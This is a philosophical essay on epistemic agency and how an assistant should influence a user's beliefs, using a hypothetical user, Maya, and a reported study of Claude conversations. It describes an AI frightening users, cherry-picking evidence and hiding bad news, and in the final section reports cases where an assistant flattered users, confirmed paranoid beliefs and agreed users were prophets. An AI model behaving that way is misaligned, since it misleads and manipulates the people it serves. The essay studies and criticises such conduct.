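The philosopher Kieran Setiya also thinks believing at will is impossible, but he objects that Hieronymi's argument would rule out things people can plainly do. If the argument worked, he says, nobody could intend to form a belief, yet he might intend to form a certain belief next month without having thought about how.

Part of Hieronymi's reply is that Setiya has the wrong picture of belief. He counts believing as a state, like being tall, and forming a belief as something a person completes. Hieronymi thinks this makes a belief too much like a document written last week and saved on a hard drive. If you ask her why she thinks the butler did it, she can give a perfectly good answer with a reason that has only just occurred to her, because you are asking about her present view, not about something she once did. According to *The Metaphysics of Responsible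 Believing*, she and the philosopher Matthew Boyle both hold that believing is a special sort of act or activity, though not a voluntary one. She admits that her remarks against Setiya's picture are inconclusive.

She also replies on his terms. "Forming a belief" might mean investigating a question, deliberating about it, directing one's attention to it or causing oneself to believe something, all of which people can intend. It might instead mean answering the question, which she readily grants nobody can intend.

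This reply seems to me to answer Setiya's example, since someone who plans to believe a particular thing next month, and doesn't yet know how, is planning to get himself to believe it. It fits slightly less well with ordinary remarks such as "I'll decide by Friday whether the roof needs replacing", which sound like intentions to answer a question. Hieronymi would have to say that the speaker intends to look into the matter until she has an answer. That is a reasonable description of the plan, because it leaves open what the answer will be.

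### From one person to two

Hieronymi writes about what people can do with their own beliefs. She remarks in passing that, in the right circumstances, people manage each other's beliefs "quite effectively", and adds in a note that control over other people needs more discussion. Using her distinction to judge how an assistant treats Maya therefore goes beyond what she argues.

It also needs some adjustment. Only Maya can settle a question for Maya. If the assistant works out whether the supplement helps, that can directly change only its own view. To influence her belief, it has to do something, such as write a reply. Strictly speaking, then, all deliberate influence on another person's beliefs is managerial. That includes teaching, so a ban on managing other people's beliefs would be absurd.

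A more useful distinction is between giving people reasons to think a claim is true and getting them to believe it in some other way. A teacher who proves a theorem wants her pupils to believe it, but they still have to follow the proof, and a pupil who spots a gap can refuse to accept the conclusion. If she instead made them so afraid of looking stupid that they stopped doubting her, they might end up with the same belief, but she would have given them no reason to think the theorem is true.

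In *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) draws a related contrast between two attitudes that people can take to each other. He asks whether blame would still make sense if prior causes determined everything people did, and he starts from ordinary feelings such as gratitude and resentment. If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt just as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent it much less. People who are open to such feelings about each other are taking what Strawson calls the participant attitude.

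The alternative is the objective attitude, which means seeing a person as someone "to be managed or handled or cured or trained". Strawson says that if you regard people in a wholly objective way, you can talk and even negotiate with them, but you can only pretend to reason with them. He thinks this attitude comes naturally towards people who are severely deranged, and to some extent towards very young children. But people can also take it towards normal adults for a while, perhaps out of curiosity, as an aid to policy or for relief from the strains of involvement.

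Strawson says that the objective attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love, and that people may handle someone for that person's own good. So an assistant could mean well and still be handling Maya if it frightened her into taking a supplement that would help her sleep.

He also criticises philosophers who defend blame and punishment as effective ways of regulating behaviour. He thinks effectiveness is not even the right sort of basis for those practices as people understand them. A similar complaint applies to defending a frightening reply on the grounds that it got Maya to believe something true. Her true belief might count in the reply's favour, but it doesn't show that anyone reasoned with her.

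Combining Hieronymi's account of settling a question with Strawson's contrast between reasoning with people and handling them yields the claim that respecting someone's agency over her beliefs means giving her things that bear on her question and letting her answer it. Neither of them makes this claim. Strawson doesn't discuss what people owe each other when they try to change each other's beliefs, or say that the objective attitude is always wrong, and Hieronymi doesn't say that managing another person's belief is wrong. The claim is about how an assistant treats its users, so it doesn't require an AI to feel gratitude or resentment.

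### Addressing the question

The resulting criterion is that an assistant should offer what it considers relevant to whether a claim is true, and let the user settle the question. For an AI, "what it considers relevant" can mean whatever its own assessment of the evidence treats as relevant.

To respect a user's epistemic agency, an assistant must both offer reasons that it thinks bear on the question and leave the user to settle it. Suppose Maya trusts astrology, and the assistant tells her that a supplement suits her star sign. She thinks this bears on whether the supplement works, so if it convinces her, she has settled the question herself. But the assistant doesn't think star signs are relevant. It picked a reason that would move her, as people do when they handle someone. An assistant could also give her only relevant evidence but wear her down by repeating it every evening until she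 agreed. In that case, it wouldn't have left her to settle the question.

In the heart medicine case, this criterion does better than the rule about leaving users a choice. The assistant can explain the danger plainly. Even if Maya can't help believing the explanation, she still has this kind of agency, because she believes it for reasons that show it to be true.

The criterion also doesn't depend on Hieronymi's claim that believing is an activity. Setiya (2013), in *Epistemic agency*, argues that people believe things for reasons and change their beliefs over time, but aren't active in belief in any further sense. If he is right, Maya's "settling" the question involves less activity than Hieronymi thinks, but giving her reasons for a belief still differs from causing the belief in some other way.

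In reply (c), the assistant frightens Maya about her insomnia. The harm insomnia does bears on whether she should treat it, but not on whether this supplement works. If she reasoned clearly from what the assistant told her, she would conclude that a remedy would be very good to have, and perhaps that believing she had found one would be a relief. Hieronymi's argument implies that these considerations can't settle whether she *has* found one. So if the reply leads Maya to believe the supplement works, something else must have produced that belief.

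The fear may simply cause the belief. Hieronymi mentions someone who is frightened by a threat that will be carried out unless she believes something, and who just finds herself believing it. Hieronymi doesn't count this as believing at will, and it isn't evaluative control either. But it seems more likely that the fear changes how Maya reads the trials, so that she gives the favourable ones too much weight. In that case she does settle the question, using evidence that bears on it, and the reply fails mainly because of what the assistant gave her.

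Admitting the trick to Maya afterwards might not undo its effect. Setiya's argument against believing at will assumes that nobody can hold a belief they think is unjustified. Hieronymi disagrees, and suggests that someone having an affair may be convinced that their lover will leave his or her spouse while being fully aware that they have no grounds for thinking so. If that is possible, Maya might learn that her belief came from fear and still hold it.

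An assistant can still tell users frightening facts. If Maya had asked whether her insomnia was worth treating, the same sentences about its effects would have addressed her question. As in Hieronymi's exam example, whether it is appropriate to state such a fact depends on what the fact is supposed to be a reason for. A doctor who tells a patient about a dangerous drug interaction may alarm her, but she needs to know about the danger.

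An assistant also has to choose its tone, the order of its points and how much to say at once, and none of these choices is evidence about whether the supplement works. Some of them require thinking about Maya in a fairly objective way, such as predicting which words will confuse her. Strawson allows that the two attitudes are not wholly exclusive. A gentle or simple explanation can help her weigh what it contains, but it becomes a problem if the tone convinces her instead of the content.

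Reply (d) fails more simply, because the assistant endorses the supplement because of Maya's hopes, which it doesn't consider evidence. Reply (e), the bare verdict, may pass. If the assistant is usually right about such things, its opinion bears on the question, although Maya has little to check it with. Reply (b) is awkward because every favourable finding in it bears on the question, so a one-sided selection of true facts can technically satisfy the criterion.

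### The worried sleeper

Hieronymi discusses a case, which she credits to the philosopher Tom Kelly, where you look for evidence because you want a particular belief. You can't sleep because you are worried about whether your friends got home safely through a storm. You could sleep if you believed they had, so you phone them. If they answer from home, you have the belief you wanted and excellent evidence for it.

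You have managed your own belief for an extrinsic reason, yet it's hard to see anything wrong with that. Hieronymi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of reason. Your wish to sleep is a reason to make the call, and to try again if the line is busy, but only what you learn from the call can support a conclusion about where your friends are.

Now suppose Maya is the one lying awake, because her sister is driving home through the storm. The assistant can see the sister's shared location, and checks it because believing that her sister is safe would comfort Maya. It finds that the sister is home and tells Maya. This meets the criterion, since the location bears directly on Maya's question. The motive doesn't make the evidence less reliable, just as it doesn't when you phone your friends. An assistant may therefore look for true evidence because the resulting belief would comfort the user.

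But the assistant must not also let the wish to comfort her determine what it reports. Suppose the location shows that the car has been standing on a flooded road for an hour. If the assistant keeps quiet because the news would upset her, it is shaping her beliefs about her sister to keep her comfortable. When the news is good, this assistant and an honest one would send the same message, so telling them apart means asking what each would have done if the news had been bad.

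The phone call is also an unusually easy case because its evidence is close to conclusive. If your friends answer from their kitchen, they are home, whatever your reason for calling. Hieronymi's other example is harder. You have already decided to buy a house, and you do some research to calm your anxiety about the housing market. No single article will settle how the market will do, so it matters when you stop reading. Suppose that one forecast in five is optimistic, and you read forecasts at random until you find an optimistic one. The chance of finding one in the first ten is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%, even if the pessimistic forecasters are right. Hieronymi says that extrinsic reasons can support continuing an investigation. In this case they can also bias its result, because they affect when you stop reading.

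When you do this to yourself, you know about the gloomy forecasts you read along the way, and you may find it hard to be reassured by the last one. When an assistant does the searching, Maya sees only what it passes on. A search that would be harmless or a bit foolish if she did it alone can therefore mislead her. The assistant can avoid this by telling her what else it found. "One forecast is optimistic, but the four others I read were not" may be less soothing, but it gives her the information she would have had if she had done the reading herself.

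Maya might prefer not to be told everything. She could ask the assistant to check on her sister and to message her only if her sister gets home. She would then be managing her own mind, and the assistant would be doing roughly what the telephone does for the worried sleeper. She would also know what silence meant, so if no message had come by two in the morning, she would have some reason to worry. If the assistant adopted the same policy without telling her, she could easily take its silence to mean there was no news.

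## Control through inquiry, sources and habits

When Maya lies awake and asks the assistant to check on her sister, she decides to ask, but she doesn't decide what she will believe when it answers. Much of people's control over their beliefs works like this. Maya looked into a supplement rather than her evening coffee, asked an assistant rather than a pharmacist, and will stop reading when she thinks she has read enough. Acting differently at any of these points might have led her to a different belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Holcot, who thought nobody could settle an open question by an act of will, allowed that people have some control over their beliefs "indirectly".

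Habits give people similar control. The encyclopedia mentions curiosity, open-mindedness and careful reflection, which people can cultivate without aiming at any particular belief. If Maya gets used to asking who paid for a trial, the habit will affect what she believes about products she hasn't heard of yet.

### Responsibility without choice

Peels (2018) bases responsibility for belief on this sort of influence. He holds that, with a few exceptions, people have no intentional control over what they believe, but that what they do or don't do can affect their beliefs. According to a review of his book *Responsible Belief* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they can affect the mechanisms that produce their beliefs, their situation as knowers and their intellectual virtues. Very roughly, someone believes a claim responsibly if she had control over such factors and either met her intellectual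 obligations or has an excuse for not meeting them. An obligation is intellectual if neglecting it would lead to a bad belief, which for Peels can mean one that is badly supported, morally bad or bad for the believer.

Suppose Maya reads only the manufacturer's website and comes to believe that a supplement is safe with her heart medicine. After reading it, she may be unable to believe anything else. But she could have asked a pharmacist, who would have changed her mind. In Peels's view, her responsibility for the belief derives from her responsibility for not asking.

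One could object that this makes Maya responsible for her research but not really for her belief. That may be a problem for a theory of blame, but it matters less here, because an assistant can leave research to a user whether or not the user is also responsible for the resulting belief.

Maya can also have an excuse, and so be blameless, even when her epistemic agency has not been respected. If the manufacturer had disguised its website as a medical journal, she might not be to blame for trusting it, but she would still have lost some of her control over which evidence reached her.

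Alston doubted that influence over our beliefs was enough, partly because attempts to acquire a particular belief rarely succeed. He also thought that someone could do everything we might reasonably ask of her and still hold a belief on poor grounds, perhaps because of the community she grew up in.

The low success rate shouldn't trouble Maya, who wants to find out whether the supplement works. If she could reliably steer her reading towards the answer she hoped for, she would learn nothing from it. Alston's other doubt is more serious. Even if Maya chose her source carefully and stopped at a sensible point, reply (b) would still mislead her because it reports only the favourable findings. Her influence over which sources she uses protects her only if some of those within her reach are honest.

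### Locke and Proast on force

Locke argued in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) that threats can't produce belief. He wrote that the human understanding "cannot be compelled to the belief of anything by outward force".

Jonas Proast, an Oxford chaplain, published a reply the next year. Proast, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd*, reduces Locke's case to a single argument:

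1. There is only one true religion.
2. Nobody can be saved by it without believing that it is true.
3. Reason and argument produce this belief, and force does not.
4. So force is of no use in bringing people to the true religion.
5. So nobody has a right to use force for that purpose.

Proast accepts the first three steps but denies that the fourth follows. He says force can't convince anyone, but it can work "indirectly and at a distance" by making people consider reasons that would convince them and that they would otherwise ignore.

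He thought people needed the push because they rarely examine their religion. They adopt it because of their upbringing or because they admire someone, and grow fond of it because it is theirs. If they look into it at all, they study only how its champions defend it, which makes them surer of it and angrier with anyone who suggests examining both sides. A penalty might at least make them ask whether their opinion is worth the trouble it causes them.

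Proast ruled out torture, execution and the loss of people's estates, partly because such cruelty makes both victims and onlookers hate the religion behind it. He would allow as much force as it ordinarily takes to get a person of common discretion to weigh the matter carefully, but he didn't say how much that was.

Locke answered in *A Second Letter Concerning Toleration* (1690), writing as if he were not the author of the first. He claimed that Proast had "plainly yielded up the Question" by rejecting severe punishments. But Proast had conceded only that severe punishments don't work, and the point of his reply was to defend milder ones. The two men went on to argue about the phrase "at a distance". Proast reports in *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691) that Locke said he could understand it only as meaning "by accident".

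Three centuries later, Waldron (1988), in *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, asked whether Locke's argument could dissuade a persecutor today, and judged it "inadequate and unconvincing". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy* explains, Waldron objects that the argument shows, at best, that it is irrational to persecute people in order to convert them, so a ruler who persecutes them to keep the peace can ignore it. He also agrees with Proast that force can change beliefs indirectly, because a ruler can control which books people read and which arguments they hear. Waldron calls these influences part of the "surrounding apparatus" of belief (quoted in *Between Subject and Magistrate*).

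Having involuntary beliefs doesn't protect a person from control by others, and may make her more vulnerable to it. If Maya's beliefs depend on the evidence that reaches her rather than on her will, anyone who controls that evidence has a good deal of control over her beliefs.

Proast's penalties are supposed to make people consider more, while Waldron's censorship makes them consider less. But Proast wanted to lay "Thorns and Briars" only in the wrong path, so people who held the true religion for equally poor reasons would face no penalties. An assistant would do something similar if it asked Maya for her evidence whenever she disagreed with it and praised her judgment whenever she agreed.

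Some of Locke's defenders argue that force does fail. Bou-Habib (2003), in *Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution*, reads Locke as mainly concerned with sincerity, and according to the encyclopedia he thinks Locke regarded inquiry under duress as insincere. *Lockean Toleration and the Victim's Perspective* (2015) highlights Locke's point that persecution makes its victims distrustful and so less likely to convert. Neither defence helps much with an assistant, because Maya inquires sincerely and has no reason to distrust an assistant that quietly selects what she sees.

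Two other arguments that the encyclopedia describes apply better to assistants. Richard Vernon argues that people want to hold the right beliefs for the right reasons, and so would not consent to a system in which irrelevant reasons might influence them. Alex Tuckness considers what would happen if every ruler followed the rule "use force to promote the true religion". Many would promote a false religion because they are wrong about which one is true. A rule that lets an assistant narrow what its users see whenever it is right has the same problem. Mistaken assistants would follow it too, and their users would have little chance of noticing.

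### Keeping the inquiry open

If people control their beliefs mainly through their inquiries, an assistant can respect that control by giving the user sources she can check, letting her see the serious alternatives, and not pressing her to stop inquiring.

Maya needs choices that can make a difference to what she believes. Suppose the assistant offers her four links, all to pages it picked because they praise the supplement. She can open them in any order and stop whenever she likes, but nothing she does with them will make a difference to what she believes. Peels counts an act as influence only if it makes a difference.

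In the heart medicine case, too, every good source would tell Maya the same thing, but they would agree because the combination is dangerous, not because the assistant had chosen only sources that agree. An inquiry is open if what she finds depends on what evidence exists. The assistant therefore doesn't have to invent a second side, and the alternatives worth showing her may be other ways to sleep better.

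This criterion deals with reply (b) more easily than the requirement to offer relevant reasons did. Maya does not know that other trials exist, so she has no reason to look for them.

Reply (e), which gives a sound verdict without reasons, is a milder failure. Suppose it reads, "The evidence doesn't settle whether this works." Maya can't check this, because the reply mentions no trials. She can ask for them, though, and if the assistant then gives them, she can continue her inquiry after one extra question. But she may not think to ask, so the assistant would do better to name the main trials on each side straight away. If it had also told her there was no point in reading further, the reply would fail outright, however sound the verdict.

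A source can also be checkable in principle but too hard for the user to check. A forty-page trial report may be no use to Maya on her own, but she could show it to her pharmacist. She can't do much with the phrase "studies suggest" because it doesn't identify a study.

Maya may want only a verdict, and deciding when to stop inquiring is part of the control the assistant is supposed to respect. If it refused to answer until she had read the trials, it would be using a very mild version of Proast's method. The criterion requires the assistant to make further inquiry possible, whether or not she pursues it.

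### Does guided checking teach people to check?

An assistant could go further and guide users through the evidence, so that they might learn to investigate for themselves. In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested this with 961 US adults, who judged whether claims about politics, public health and international relations were supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence.

The researchers built Althea, an AI fact-checking system. One group used it in a guided mode, where they chose among strategies such as examining the source or comparing opposing arguments, and updated their judgments as they went. A second group read a suggested verdict with its supporting sources. A third group checked the claim themselves, and a control group read unrelated news. About ten days later, participants took another quiz without Althea. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

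| Group | First session | Ten days later, same claims | Ten days later, new claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided reasoning | 83.5 | 58.3 | 58.7 |
| Supplied verdict | 84.0 | 57.5 | 60.8 |
| Own search | 73.2 | not tested | 77.1 |
| Unrelated news | 59.1 | 49.3 | 61.4 |

Both versions of Althea helped a great deal at first, and by the same amount. On new claims ten days later, neither group did better or worse than people who had only read the news, so the experiment gives no sign that a single session with an AI fact-checker damages people's judgment. The median session lasted only 14 minutes, which is little time to learn a skill.

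The people who had searched for themselves did much better on the new claims, but this result is less certain. The researchers recruited them later instead of assigning them at random alongside the others, and only 45.8% of them came back for the second quiz, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups. Perhaps only the keenest returned, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result, because those who returned had averaged about 76% in the first session, not far above the 73% for everyone who started.

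Other explanations are possible. The searchers had practised without Althea and took the second quiz without it, so less had changed for them. Their original instructions also let them use any websites or tools, and since they took part online, some may have looked up the new claims too. If so, they had kept a habit of checking rather than become better at spotting falsehoods, though such a habit is the sort of influence Peels has in mind.

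Searching does not guarantee accuracy. Churina and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that asking people to search online could increase their belief in false claims.

The experiment doesn't directly compare replies like (a) and (e). The supplied verdicts came with sources, which made them more open than (e). The paper is also inconsistent about whether the guided mode withheld a verdict or gave one after the user reviewed the evidence. Accuracy in the first session was almost the same in both modes, so any argument for the guided mode needs another basis, such as the value of reaching a judgment oneself.

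Participants' comments show that guidance can also stop people from pursuing a question. One woman using the guided mode could choose how to investigate a claim, but when she wanted to know who owned a trust connected with it, the system directed her back to the original question. A man who had read the supplied verdicts wanted less help: "I want it to fetch the documents so I can read them."

### Belief offloading

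Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head to save mental effort, as people do when they store passwords on a computer. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that people can also offload the work of forming, keeping or revising beliefs. They give three conditions for this:

1. Dependence: the person adopts the belief partly because of what the AI system said or how it framed the matter.
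2. Commitment or action: she goes on to reason from the belief or act on it.
3. Sustained conformity: her later thinking and behaviour stay in line with what the system said.

In an example from Guingrich and colleagues, someone who has just moved to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket, and she keeps shopping there. In time she and others come to see her as rather posh, though her own values would have led her to the cheaper ALDI. In the contrasting example, a user offloads only the search, hears that Waitrose is nearer but more expensive, and chooses ALDI.

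The difference between the shoppers fits the open-inquiry criterion well, because only the second shopper could see an alternative. In another example, someone asks a chatbot for help wording a complaint to a romantic partner. The chatbot supplies the wording, but also suggests that the partner has been inconsiderate or immature. The user starts an argument on that basis and comes to see the relationship differently. The user had asked only how to word the complaint, but the chatbot opened a second inquiry, into whether the partner was inconsiderate, and closed it in the same reply.

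However, the three conditions are too broad to test whether something has gone wrong. If the assistant tells Maya that the supplement is dangerous with her heart medicine, and she avoids it for the rest of her life, she meets all three. Guingrich and colleagues try to distinguish offloading from ordinary testimony by saying that an AI system frames or generates a claim that the person would not have produced independently, but a doctor who gives a diagnosis does that too.

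Their distinction between delegation and offloading is more useful. Someone who delegates has the system do the research but makes the decision themselves. Someone who offloads endorses a claim mainly because the system endorsed it, or keeps believing it because the system keeps affirming it. Even this distinction seems too strict for Maya's question about her heart medicine, because her only sensible way of deciding whether two substances interact may be to decide whom to trust.

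### Taking an assistant's word

People learn most of what they know from others. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony and expertise of others. If epistemic agency required people to work everything out for themselves, hardly anyone would have much of it.

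Churina and colleagues come close to requiring this. They attribute to Elgin the view that a system that gives a user a verified conclusion replaces her epistemic agency instead of supporting it. It would be strange to say that about a pharmacist who answers Maya's question correctly. Maya exercises her agency by going to the pharmacist, and she might exercise it less well if she insisted on reading the chemistry herself.

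Locke's *Letter* says that nobody can "blindly" leave it to someone else to decide what faith to embrace, or "conform his faith to the dictates of another". If this means that people can't believe something on command, it seems right. But they can believe something because someone likely to know has told them, and that isn't blind deference. *Locke's Ethics of Virtuous Thinking* (Thébert, 2022) describes Locke's main rule for belief as matching the strength of one's assent to the available evidence. When Maya takes someone's word, much of her evidence is that person's reliability.

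So Maya can exercise agency in deferring to an assistant if she has some reason to think it reliable on that kind of question, and would trust it less if it turned out not to be. If her pharmacist has confirmed its answers about several medicines, she has a fair reason to believe its next answer without checking. It helps if the assistant says how sure it is, because if it always sounds equally confident, she can't tell how confident to be in each answer.

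She starts to lose agency when her trust no longer depends on how reliable the assistant is. She might extend her trust from questions about medicines to questions about her sister's motives, where nobody has checked the assistant's answers, or trust it because it writes well. She might also stop noticing its mistakes because she no longer checks other sources. This can happen even if no single reply is at fault. Marchal and colleagues warn that poorly aligned AI systems could weaken people's cognitive skills, which would make it harder for users to tell when their trust is misplaced.

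Marchal and colleagues propose that AI systems should earn trust through demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behavior. Maya can't establish all this alone, so she would have to rely on further testimony from testers, journalists or other users. Part of the checking therefore falls to other people, as it does when she trusts her pharmacist and relies on examiners and regulators.

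An assistant has a reason to cite sources even for users who never open them. If a newspaper misreports a trial, one of its thousands of readers may write in to correct it, but if an assistant misreports the trial to a user, she may be the only person who sees the mistake. If the assistant names the trial, she can at least show the claim to someone who could tell her it was wrong.

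## Reflection and endorsement

Maya can't check most of what an assistant tells her, but she can sometimes ask herself whether she is right to believe it. Many philosophers think that a belief is fully a person's own only if she can examine it and endorse it. If so, an assistant might respect Maya's epistemic agency by influencing her only in ways she would endorse. Whether this is a good rule depends on when she endorses the influence and what she knows at the time.

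### Standing back from a belief

Sosa (2015), in *Knowledge, Reflection, and Action*, distinguishes two sorts of knowledge. People get animal knowledge from reliable abilities such as sight and memory, without needing to think about those abilities. Reflective knowledge also requires them to endorse the belief as reliably formed. Sosa thinks people can get through an ordinary day mostly on animal knowledge, and he sees nothing wrong with that. But in a courtroom, laboratory or doctor's office, they have to weigh reasons and reach a judgment.

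For Sosa, to judge is to affirm a claim, aloud or to oneself, with the aim of getting it right. A person considering a claim can affirm it, deny it or suspend judgment, and to choose well she must estimate how likely she is to be wrong. Suppose Maya tries to read the dose on the supplement's label at three in the morning. Sosa would have her consider her skill at reading small print, the shape she is in (she has hardly slept) and her situation (the only light comes from her phone). If a mistake is too likely, she should suspend judgment.

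This assessment can be quick and even unconscious. Sosa compares suspending judgment to the way a driver deep in conversation still brakes at a red light, following a policy she isn't thinking about. But the quality of the assessment matters. According to a review of his book *Judgment and Agency* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the highest form of success for Sosa requires skill both in answering the question and in setting out to answer it. If Maya read the dose correctly but had no idea whether she could read in that light, she would fall short of this.

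Richard Moran starts from how people know their own minds. If someone asks Maya whether she believes it will rain, she will think about the weather, not about herself. Moran argues that this makes sense only if her belief is up to her, in that her conclusion about the rain determines what she believes. In *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*, Gertler (2018) calls philosophers "agentialists" if, like Moran, they trace self-knowledge to people's ability to fit their attitudes to their reasons. Gertler defends the rival view that people know their own beliefs on empirical grounds.

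Moran also distinguishes a theoretical stance towards one's own attitudes from a deliberative one. Maya might notice that she panics whenever the bottle is nearly empty, and conclude that she must believe the supplement works. This is the theoretical stance. She would be learning about her belief much as she might learn about a stranger's, and could even think it was silly. If she instead asked whether the supplement works and concluded that it does, she would be taking the deliberative stance, and endorsing the belief rather than just reporting it. *Agent-Awareness in Reflective Knowledge* applies this contrast to Sosa's work, and separates merely being aware of an attitude from being aware of it as an agent.

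In *Accounting for doxastic agency*, Keeling (2023) asks why reasoning gives people this special relation to a belief when other ways of acquiring one don't. In her example, Sally visits a hypnotist to quit smoking, but the hypnotist mixes up two patients and gets her to believe that open water is safe. Sally's actions led to the belief, but only by accident, so nobody would give her credit for it.

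Keeling answers that people are aware of what they are doing when they reason. Sally might switch every few seconds between thinking about what to put in her sourdough and whether a certain politician is any good, without confusing the two sets of reasons. She knows which thoughts are part of making up her mind about the politician. Keeling thinks this awareness is part of what gives Sally agency over the resulting belief.

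People can be aware of making up their minds without approving of how they do it. Keeling thinks that agency also requires endorsement, but treats this as a separate claim. She also allows that people can think they are exercising agency when they aren't. They may confabulate, sincerely giving an explanation of their own attitudes that isn't the real one. So even if Maya feels that she worked out for herself that the supplement helps, she might not have.

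### Is reflection just more belief formation?

Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers expect too much of reflection. Suppose the worry about Maya's belief in the supplement is that it simply happened to her. If she reflects and concludes that the belief is well founded, that conclusion is another belief, which may also have simply happened to her. If she needs to reflect on the conclusion as well, she will never finish. If she doesn't, it is unclear why the first belief needed reflection.

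Kornblith also uses findings from psychology to question whether beliefs that survive scrutiny are any better for it. For example, if Maya's hopes made her read the favourable trials too generously, they could also make her too generous when she reviews that reading.

One reply to the regress is that a belief may only need to be *able* to survive reflection. Maya would then need good reasons that she could find if she looked, but not an endless series of reviews. Smithies responds to Kornblith in *Reflection On* (2016) by sketching a role for reflection in justifying beliefs. Other critics point out that people also reflect together. Maya's pharmacist doesn't share her hopes, so his questions might expose a mistake she would miss however long she thought about it.

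Kornblith also doubts whether people are active when they reason. Maya doesn't decide to reach her conclusion. Galen Strawson similarly thinks that people can set their minds to a problem and bring their attention back when it wanders, but do little else. "The rest is waiting, seeing if anything happens," he writes.

Jenkins replies in *The activity of reasoning* that Kornblith and Strawson look at the parts of reasoning but overlook the activity as a whole. If you walk around the room to stretch your legs, you have an aim, even if you never consciously set it. Likewise, if Maya is trying to figure out whether the supplement works, her aim is to know whether it does, and she pursues that aim in each inference she draws. Digestion may also have an aim of sorts, but it isn't the aim of the person digesting.

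This seems right about reasoning. People looking for their keys don't choose where the keys will turn up, but searching is still something they do. Jenkins finds less convincing Moran's argument that people must be active in reasoning because they know what they are doing without observing themselves. People also know without observation that they are in pain, even though being in pain isn't something they do.

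Setiya has a different objection. He grants that people do many things that affect their beliefs, from gathering evidence to hiring a hypnotist, but he argues that none of this makes believing itself active, because a belief is a state and states are static. Boyle takes the opposite view, that a rational person's belief in a proposition is "her enduring act of holding it true".

Jacobs, in *Husserl on Epistemic Agency*, finds a position between them in the work of Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience. Suppose you are walking through a shop that seems empty, and something that looks like a person catches your attention. You turn and see another customer. Jacobs agrees with Setiya that the resulting belief is a state. But while you are attending, you are aware of the evidence and accept that things are as they appear, and she counts this acceptance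 as something you do. You don't choose it at will, because you accept what the evidence shows you. Things in the background also affect what you believe, but you can't accept or reject their influence until you notice it.

An assistant's designers don't need to settle this dispute. If Setiya is right, endorsing a belief is just holding a further belief about it, based on reasons. Maya could hold that further belief whether or not she knew how the assistant had influenced her. Kornblith's objection is more important here, because it implies that her approval can be no better than the information and judgment behind it. A rule that relies on her endorsement therefore has to specify what she knows when she gives it.

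### Three tests

At least three different tests could go by the name of endorsement:

- **Approval at the time:** Maya welcomes the reply when she gets it.
- **Informed endorsement:** if Maya learned how the reply had influenced her, she would still think her belief well founded.
- **No later regret:** Maya never comes to wish that she had not let the reply influence her.

Asking whether a user approves of an influence at the time often gives a different result from asking whether she would object after learning how it worked. If the assistant warns Maya not to combine the supplement with her heart medicine, she may be annoyed because she had been looking forward to trying it, so the warning fails the first test. But she would not object on learning that it influenced her by telling her about a real danger. She might welcome a compliment about how well she understands clinical trials, but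 object on learning how it influenced her.

The case for informed endorsement draws on Barbara Winters, who rejected Williams's argument in 1979 and defended a more modest thesis. Her thesis, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody can think both that they hold a belief and that it "originated and is sustained in a way that has no connection with" its truth.

Suppose Maya learns that a hypnotist planted her belief in the supplement, and she can think of nothing in its favour. If Winters is right, Maya can't accept all this and still recognise the belief as one she holds. She might give it up, look for evidence that supports it, or persuade herself that the hypnotist knew something about supplements.

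Winters's thesis covers both how a belief began and what sustains it now. If an advertisement first convinced Maya, but she has since read several good trials, she needn't be disturbed to learn how the advertisement worked. Informed endorsement should therefore take account of any support the belief has gained since the assistant's reply.

The thesis concerns what people can believe about their own beliefs. It doesn't by itself imply that anyone who causes a groundless belief has wronged the believer. That conclusion requires the further premise that an assistant shouldn't influence Maya in a way that works only while she fails to understand it. The premise is plausible, since such an influence relies on her not knowing something she would count against the belief.

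Hieronymi's example of the person having an affair, who knowingly holds a groundless belief, is a possible exception to Winters's thesis. If such people exist, a person can keep a belief after losing confidence in it. This is why informed endorsement requires that Maya would still think her belief well founded, not just that she would still have it.

### What users approved of and what they regretted

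*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about approval and regret from 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, on the consumer website Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models rated the conversations and summarised groups of similar ones, so the phrases below from users and Claude illustrate a pattern and are not exact quotations.

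The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone with less control over their life. It could distort their picture of reality, their judgments about what matters or is right, or the actions through which they express their values. For each, they rated the potential for distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

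| Kind of distortion | What could happen | Most common way it arose | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The user forms false beliefs | The assistant flatters the user by agreeing | 0.048% |
| Value judgment | The user hands moral judgments to the assistant | The assistant passes judgment on someone's character | None found |
| Action | The user hands over decisions that should express their values | The assistant writes complete scripts for the user | 0.018% |

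Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that even at this low rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds of distortion were rarer at the severe level, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

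In some of the severe cases, users suspected that people were watching or persecuting them, and Claude treated trivial events as proof, using words like "CONFIRMED". In others, it agreed that users were prophets or divine beings. Outright fabrication was rare. Users typically looked for agreement, got it and built further beliefs on it, and few tested those beliefs against reality.

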